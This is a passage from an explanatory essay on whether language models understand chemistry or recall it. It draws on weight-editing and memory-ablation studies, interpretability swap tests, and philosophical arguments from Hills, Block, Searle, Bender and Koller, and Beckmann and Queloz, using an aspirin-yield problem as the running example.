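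The loss on a single memorised text has high curvature, because a small change to the weights that store the text ruins the recitation. But each memorised text depends on its own combination of weights. Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 50 for one text and 0 for 999 others, and a second has a curvature of 2 for all 1,000. The first direction's average curvature is 0.05 and the second's is 2. Averaging over many texts therefore makes the directions that hold individual memories look flat and the ones that many texts share look curved.

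The researchers wrote each matrix of weights *W* as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Each component responds to one pattern in the input, *v*, and produces one pattern in the output, *u*. Its estimated curvature is how strongly typical text activates the input pattern multiplied by how much the output pattern affects the error. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up at least 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. If four components had curvatures of 5, 3, 1 and 1, this rule would keep the first two. They edited layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B this way and compared the edited model's scores with those of the original.

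| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The researchers chose the layers by checking which ones reduced recitation, so the drop in recitation is partly by design. The rest of the ordering is more informative because they did not choose the layers to spare logic or harm arithmetic. The edit also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

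The edit affected arithmetic more like recall than reasoning. On a problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, up to 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised its sums, or that exact calculation may depend on narrowly used weights without being memorised. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations. The edit also reduced recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed.

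If chemistry behaves the same way, the edited model might still identify the anhydride as the reactant that runs out first in the 1.0 mL question, but multiply wrongly or fail to recall its density. A wrong yield would then be weak evidence of whether the original model had recalled the answer. A better question would give 14.5 mmol of one reactant, 10.6 mmol of the other and a one-to-one ratio, and ask which runs out first, because answering it requires no stored fact or multiplication.

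### Switching a look-up memory on and off

In an ordinary model, facts and procedures share the same weights, so removing one tends to damage the other. Some recent models have a separate memory. At certain layers, the model uses its current activations, or the last few tokens it has read, to look up a stored entry and adds the result to its activations. Researchers can switch this memory off without changing the rest of the model.

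Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, did this in August 2026 with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Their chemistry questions came from ChemCoTBench, and these are some of the scores:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, memory off → on | Qwen3-8B, memory off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a molecule | 27% → 31% | 43% → 43% |
| Improving a molecule's properties | 23% → 31% | 13% → 19% |
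| Understanding a structure | 63% → 56% | 52% → 53% |

Scores from repeated runs of the same model had standard deviations of 3 to 11 points, so only the gains on improving properties stand out from this variation, and only modestly. On average, the memory helped little on these chemistry questions.

The memory's effect varied between questions, which the averages don't show. Bi and colleagues grouped the questions by how the model behaved without the memory. On chemistry questions where its reasoning steps had been faulty, switching the memory on raised scores by 4.71 points. This suggests that some faulty steps came from missing facts, though part of the gain may be an artefact, because a group chosen for bad performance tends to do better on any second attempt. When they grouped questions by how stable the model's answers were, the memory lowered chemistry scores by 4.45 and 3.81 points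 and raised biology scores by 2.09 and 1.82.

They then wrote rules for deciding from the question alone whether to switch the memory on. In the comparisons they plot, these rules did better than switching it on at random for the same share of questions, which supports the view that the need for look-up varies from question to question. The researchers tuned the rules separately for each task and model, so the rules may not work elsewhere. The method also only works on models that have such a memory.

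### Trying this on a chemistry question

Little of this evidence concerns chemistry. Of the five studies, only Bi and colleagues' has a dedicated chemistry test, and it measures what an added memory contributes without tracing any answer through the model. LatentChem comes closer, but the noise test on its silent steps can't distinguish retrieval from calculation.

A chemical version of the Dallas test could use the prompt "The number of carbon atoms in the drug made from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride is", where the answer is 9 and the unstated intermediate step is aspirin. If a researcher swaps aspirin for paracetamol inside the model, and the model uses that step, the answer should change to 8. If it stays at 9, the model may have taken a shortcut, or the swap may not have worked. Swaps failed in 30% of trials even on Gurnee and colleagues' larger models, mostly where the lens had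 detected the original concept only weakly. Repeating a failed swap on the same question would therefore provide little new evidence.

The yield question is much harder to test this way. The lens has one direction per token, and the name of a compound or a figure like 10.6 mmol usually takes several tokens. Number words also gave some of the poorest results in the swapping experiments, and Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether the model handles small numbers outside the word directions or the lens fails to read them. These methods also require access to the model's weights. Hong, Merullo, Bi and their colleagues worked on downloadable models of 7 to 9 billion weights, and the studies of larger models came from Anthropic, which has the weights of its own models. None of these studies covered the strongest models of late 2026, so a chemist who uses one has to rely on tests that need only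 its answers.

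## Whether passing these tests amounts to understanding

A model might answer 1.91 g when the anhydride drops to 1.0 mL, give the same answer when the question uses SMILES, and work out how much water the flask can hold before the yield falls. Whether it understands how aspirin forms depends on what understanding requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Some require a grasp of how things depend on each other, some the right inner process, and some a connection to the world outside language. Writers on tacit knowledge add practical skill that no text contains.

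### Knowing what depends on what

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a good explanation lets us work out how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills treats abilities of this kind as the mark of understanding. Someone who understands why something is so can explain it, explain similar cases, and draw the right conclusion from the reason. Smith's *Explanation, understanding, and control* (2014) similarly requires that a person can use the explanation to form sensible intentions across a range of conceivable conditions.

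A correct explanation learned by rote therefore isn't enough. A student may have heard that the flask must be dry because water destroys acetic anhydride. The student meets Hills's standard if they can also work out that 0.5 mL of water does no harm to the usual preparation, because it uses up 28 mmol of the 38 mmol of excess anhydride, but that 1.0 mL could destroy all the anhydride.

The argument that a model could understand in this sense is short:

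1. To understand why something happens is to be able to explain it correctly and to say what would happen in other conditions.
2. Changed questions and follow-up questions test these abilities.
3. Some models pass such tests over a wide range of conditions.
4. So those models understand why the things in that range happen.

Critics could reject the first premise if they think that grasping a reason is partly a conscious experience. The third premise is easier to attack, because a tester can try only a few of the possible conditions. A person who handles five well-chosen cases can usually handle a sixth, but the study of potemkin understanding gives some reason to doubt that this holds for models. Still, this account is the easiest to test. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* that theories of understanding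 have consequences for how people should reason, and that researchers can compare these consequences with studies of how people do reason.

On Hills's account, a chemist who learned everything from one textbook can still understand chemistry, so searching a model's training data doesn't test for understanding. The search matters only because a model that has stored the answer to a changed question can pass without having the ability Hills requires. A reasoning trace also doesn't have to be faithful, as long as the model can give a correct explanation when asked. A false explanation does count against the model, so the fabricated functional groups in Chem-R's traces are a failure on this account even when the answer was right.

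### The right inner process: Block's look-up machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that no amount of good conversation can guarantee intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. He imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. The machine works as follows:

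1. The questioner types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The questioner types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence, and so on for the hour.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. His argument has two premises:

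1. The look-up machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. The look-up machine has no intelligence.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The obvious objection to the first premise is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimates, using figures he admits are arbitrary, that an hour's conversation would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replies that he is refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*, so the machine only has to be logically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes his second step. It accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, and that the example therefore doesn't show that inner processes matter.

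The size of the list matters for real models because their storage is limited. A list of answers to aspirin questions that covers 1,000 possible masses of salicylic acid and 100 volumes of anhydride needs 100,000 entries, which a large model might hold. Adding 100 levels of purity and 100 amounts of stray water raises this to a billion. If the question may also name any of 1,000 starting compounds, the list needs a trillion entries, and at 50 tokens each that is about ten times the 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data. So a model that reliably answers questions with five conditions chosen at random isn't using a list of answers. It could still be using a stored procedure, and Block doesn't say whether that would be enough for intelligence. He says that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing but admits that he can't say much about what this richness is. He also expected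 that an imitation that needed fewer resources would combine a small list with a bag of tricks.

The tests that bear most directly on Block's requirement look for the source of an answer. They involve searching the training data, withholding texts, altering the trace or altering the model's internal activity. Block gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. His games are brilliant, but they are evidence of the grandmasters' skill. The same applies to a model that repeats Christopher M.'s aspirin solution. But Block also insists that a system needn't work as people do. His Martians think by quite different methods and are still intelligent, so a model doesn't fail merely because its internal steps look nothing like a chemist's.

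### A connection to the world: Searle's room and the octopus

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, asks us to imagine him locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. By following the rules, Searle passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. Set out as premises, his argument is:

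1. A person who knows no Chinese could follow a program's rules and give the same answers as a Chinese speaker.
2. That person would not understand any Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

Many critics dispute the third premise, saying that the person is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did everything in his head, he still wouldn't understand Chinese, and the system would then be part of him. But a whole can lack a property that one of its parts has (a house with a leaking roof may contain a watertight cistern), so this reply doesn't settle the question. He also argues that if any system with inputs, outputs and a program between them could understand,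 we would have to say that his stomach understands.

The argument also depends on a wider theory of mind. Its target is functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles and not by the material that plays those roles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. A functionalist has a reason to think that the right program could produce understanding, whatever the man in the room feels. Searle holds that only a machine with causal powers equivalent to those of a brain could think. The encyclopedia entry also describes a position between these two, on which running a program might create understanding without consciousness.

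Testing a model's answers can't show whether it meets Searle's requirement for understanding, because he stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. Looking inside the model can't show this either, because he allows the room to run any formal program. He must therefore reach the same verdict about a model that works out 1.91 g and one that repeats 2.61 g, though a chemist has good reason to prefer the first.

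One common reply to Searle puts the program in a robot. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, its supporters draw on causal theories of reference. The thought is that the man in the room can't attach meanings to the symbols because nothing links him to the things they stand for. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make this missing link the centre of an argument about language models:

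1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form (marks or sounds) and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model trained only to predict strings of text receives only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn the relation.
4. So such a model can't learn meaning, and can't understand.

In Bender and Koller's illustration, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, and then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages before. Then an angry bear chases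 her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus can't help.

The second premise doesn't describe the models of 2026, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning go beyond predicting strings of text, and developers also train many models on images. Bender and Koller foresaw part of this when they accepted that a model could learn some meaning from data that go beyond form, such as computer code with unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. A reward for calculating the right yield arguably provides the same sort of information.

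The third premise is also less secure than it was in 2020. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on written lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that two research teams could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When the teams altered that stored position, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. So a model can recover from form alone a structure that the text never describes. Bender and Koller could answer that the board exists only as a pattern of moves, and that nothing connects the model's square E3 to a square on a physical board. Beckmann and Queloz also caution that a board with 64 squares and three states for each is a much simpler world than ours.

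A model that gives the same answer for "salicylic acid" and `O=C(O)c1ccccc1O` has shown less evidence of understanding than it seems, because the test only compares one written form with another. Bender and Koller accept that, if their argument is right, a program could translate accurately between two languages without understanding either. Better evidence would come from questions that connect words with things, such as identifying the tube of impure aspirin among three photographed after an iron(III) chloride test, or predicting a measurement on a compound that nobody has made. A model that often got these right would have a usable link between its words and the laboratory, even if people had built most of that link for it.

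### Skills that nobody has written down

Chemists also learn with their hands. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using written sources alone, and the ones that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

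1. Carrying out a preparation well takes skills that nobody has fully put into words.
2. A language model learns from words and other records.
3. So a language model lacks part of what a competent chemist knows.

I think this argument establishes that models lack a skill, but concluding that they lack understanding requires a further premise. A theoretical chemist who has never filtered a crystal may have a better understanding of why aspirin crystallises than a technician who filters crystals every day. Collins himself later argued that people can master the language of a specialism without practising it. He tested this by answering questions about gravitational waves, a field he had studied for years as a sociologist, and physicists who read his answers couldn't reliably tell them from a physicist's.

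None of the written tests can detect a missing hand skill. The nearest evidence is from BenchBench-Protocol, where models were worse at judging which approach an expert would prefer than at drawing conclusions from evidence. Experts could have learned that judgement at the bench. Testing the skill itself would require giving one novice the model's written procedure and another an experienced chemist's spoken advice, then comparing their products.

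### The case that models understand something

The main evidence for understanding comes from two findings described earlier. Models have solved problems that had no published answer, and in the Dallas example a model's internal steps matched the steps that the question requires. Neither is easy to explain if models only repeat text. The two findings come from different models, however, and nobody has traced the solution of an open problem inside the model that produced it.

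In a much smaller experiment, a model moved from stored answers to a rule. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The model soon got every training example right but still did badly on new sums, as it would if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

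The researchers then found that the model turned each number into an angle, with 113 steps making a full circle. For 55 the angle is 175.2° and for 71 it is 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. Because angles wrap around, the model needed no separate rule for the remainder. A single circle gives nearby answers, such as 12 and 14, almost as high a score, so the model combined circles turning at five different speeds, and only the right answer scored well on all of them. Training also penalised large weights, and keeping a memorised table increased that penalty. When the researchers disabled parts of the network at various stages of training, they found that the angle method had formed gradually, before the stored answers disappeared.

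Beckmann and Queloz argue from cases like this that models can have three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it links different descriptions of one thing to a single internal feature. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers turned it up to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding means linking such features into facts and tracking those facts as they change, as Othello-GPT does. Principled understanding means having a rule that connects many facts, like the rotation rule for addition.

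They assume that understanding consists in seeing how things are connected, which Searle would reject. Someone who accepts this assumption can still object that the clearest example of a rule comes from a tiny model that only did addition. A large model has room for both the table and the rule.

### The case that they don't

Critics point to combinations of success and failure that would be very strange in a person. GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then couldn't follow it. Chem-R gave the right molecule after reasoning about nitrogen atoms that the molecule doesn't contain.

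1. A person who understands a subject doesn't combine correct statements with elementary failures to apply them, or invent features of a molecule to justify a correct answer.
2. Models do both.
3. So models don't understand, and their correct answers must have some other source.

The first premise is partly false. Students often define terms they can't use, and people give inaccurate accounts of their own reasons. Still, a chemist who had just drawn a molecule without nitrogen would hardly cite nitrogen atoms when explaining it, so the Chem-R example is the more troubling of the two. The second premise is truer of some models than of others. In the potemkin study, o3-mini contradicted its own examples far less often than GPT-4o did, and Chem-R is a small model. The evidence supports a conclusion only about particular models and concepts.

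Beckmann and Queloz think that models understand some things, but they raise a different difficulty. They describe a large model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side, from recited text and crude shortcuts to general rules. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism to estimate the total at roughly 92 and others to work out its final digits, and combined the results to get 95. Poor mechanisms can also override good ones. In one study of logical arguments, researchers found a part of the model that followed the form of an argument correctly, but other parts, which responded to whether the statements were plausible, could overwhelm it. Beckmann and Queloz argue that even wide success on tests can't show whether a few general rules or many shortcuts produced it, so it doesn't justify the trust that we would give a person with the same score.

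That seems too strong, because the choice of test matters. A model that relies on many shortcuts should do well on questions like those in training and badly on unusual combinations, such as the powder that is part salicylic acid and part aspirin. If a model answers hundreds of such combinations correctly, either its shortcuts cover the subject very well or it has something more general. But they are right that a chemist can't know in advance which new question will set off a bad shortcut.

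### Experts recall things too

Relying on recall doesn't rule out understanding, since most experts rely on it too. A chemist knows the molar mass of aspirin by heart and sees at a glance that 5.0 mL of anhydride is plenty. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in *Perception in Chess* (1973) how much expertise depends on stored patterns. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, a chess master could put back far more of the pieces than a beginner, but this advantage almost vanished when the pieces were placed at random.

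So an expert must differ from a reciter in what they do when the stored pattern doesn't fit. An expert who sees 1.0 mL of anhydride should notice that something is unusual and do the calculation. Beckmann and Queloz claim that people have a distinctive ability to override their shortcuts and look for fewer, more general principles, but even good scientists don't always do this. In the study of logical arguments, models accepted a valid argument less often when it was about apples being "institutions" than when it was about apples being fruits. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

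Students also do much worse on unfamiliar versions of chemistry questions. In *Concept Learning versus Problem Solving*, Susan Nurrenbern and Miles Pickering (1987) gave chemistry students ordinary calculations on gases and reacting quantities, along with questions that showed the same ideas as drawings of molecules. The students did far better on the calculations. Their teachers had presumably assumed that students who could do the calculations understood the chemistry. Nurrenbern and Pickering weren't testing memory as tests of models do, and drawings may be harder for other reasons, but a model with the same gap would look very much like potemkin understanding.

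There is little direct evidence on how people and models compare on the same altered questions. Most studies of altered questions tested only models. Zhang and colleagues timed people, but the old and new problems were matched in difficulty. A useful study would give the 5.0 mL and 1.0 mL versions to models, first-year students and professional chemists, and compare their wrong answers as well as their scores. If most of the students who fail also answer 2.61 g, that answer is weak evidence of anything peculiar to models. If professional chemists rarely give that answer and a model often does, the model understands limiting reagents only as well as a student does, however well it scores on the rest of chemistry.

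### Understanding of another kind, or by degrees

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat whether models understand as a yes-or-no question. Mitchell and Krakauer's *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) surveys the dispute over whether such models understand language, and the situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) reports that they concluded the field needs to define "different modes of understanding", and that a machine's understanding may differ from a person's. This view fits Block's Martians, but it is hard to test without more detail, because almost any failure could count as a sign of a different mode.

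Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanism handles a given task. They also distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training and then applies, from fluid understanding, which means finding a new principle on the spot. They illustrate fluid understanding with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver uses a few pairs of coloured grids to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. They write that these puzzles are usually harder for models than for people, and they mention critics who reduce models to collections of heuristics or, in Subbarao Kambhampati's phrase from 2025, "procedural knowledge".

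That comparison describes the models available when Beckmann and Queloz wrote, and newer ones may do much better. Their more lasting point is that even a stored procedure can embody a grasp of structure, as the rotation rule does. On their view, a model that applies a general procedure for limiting reagents understands something, although it learned the procedure in training and may not be able to invent another.

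A simpler middle position is that understanding comes in degrees and varies by subject. Searle accepts that there are degrees. He says he understands stories in English well, in French less well, in German less still, and in Chinese not at all. But he denies that computers understand to any degree. *Understanding Understanding* leaves more room for computers. It proposes a single framework in which the questions, answers and explanations can vary, so a tester has to state which questions a system should handle and what counts as a good answer and a good explanation.

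Applied to chemistry, this position would give a model a separate result for each topic. On ChemIQ, for example, GPT-5 almost never miscounted bonds but failed nearly all of the hardest NMR questions. It would be odd to ask whether that model understands chemistry, as it would be for a student with those marks. On an account like Hills's, the model probably understands how the atoms in a SMILES string connect, but its record on NMR gives no reason to say it understands that topic. This position won't satisfy anyone who shares Searle's view, since he would say that even a model with top marks in every topic understood nothing.
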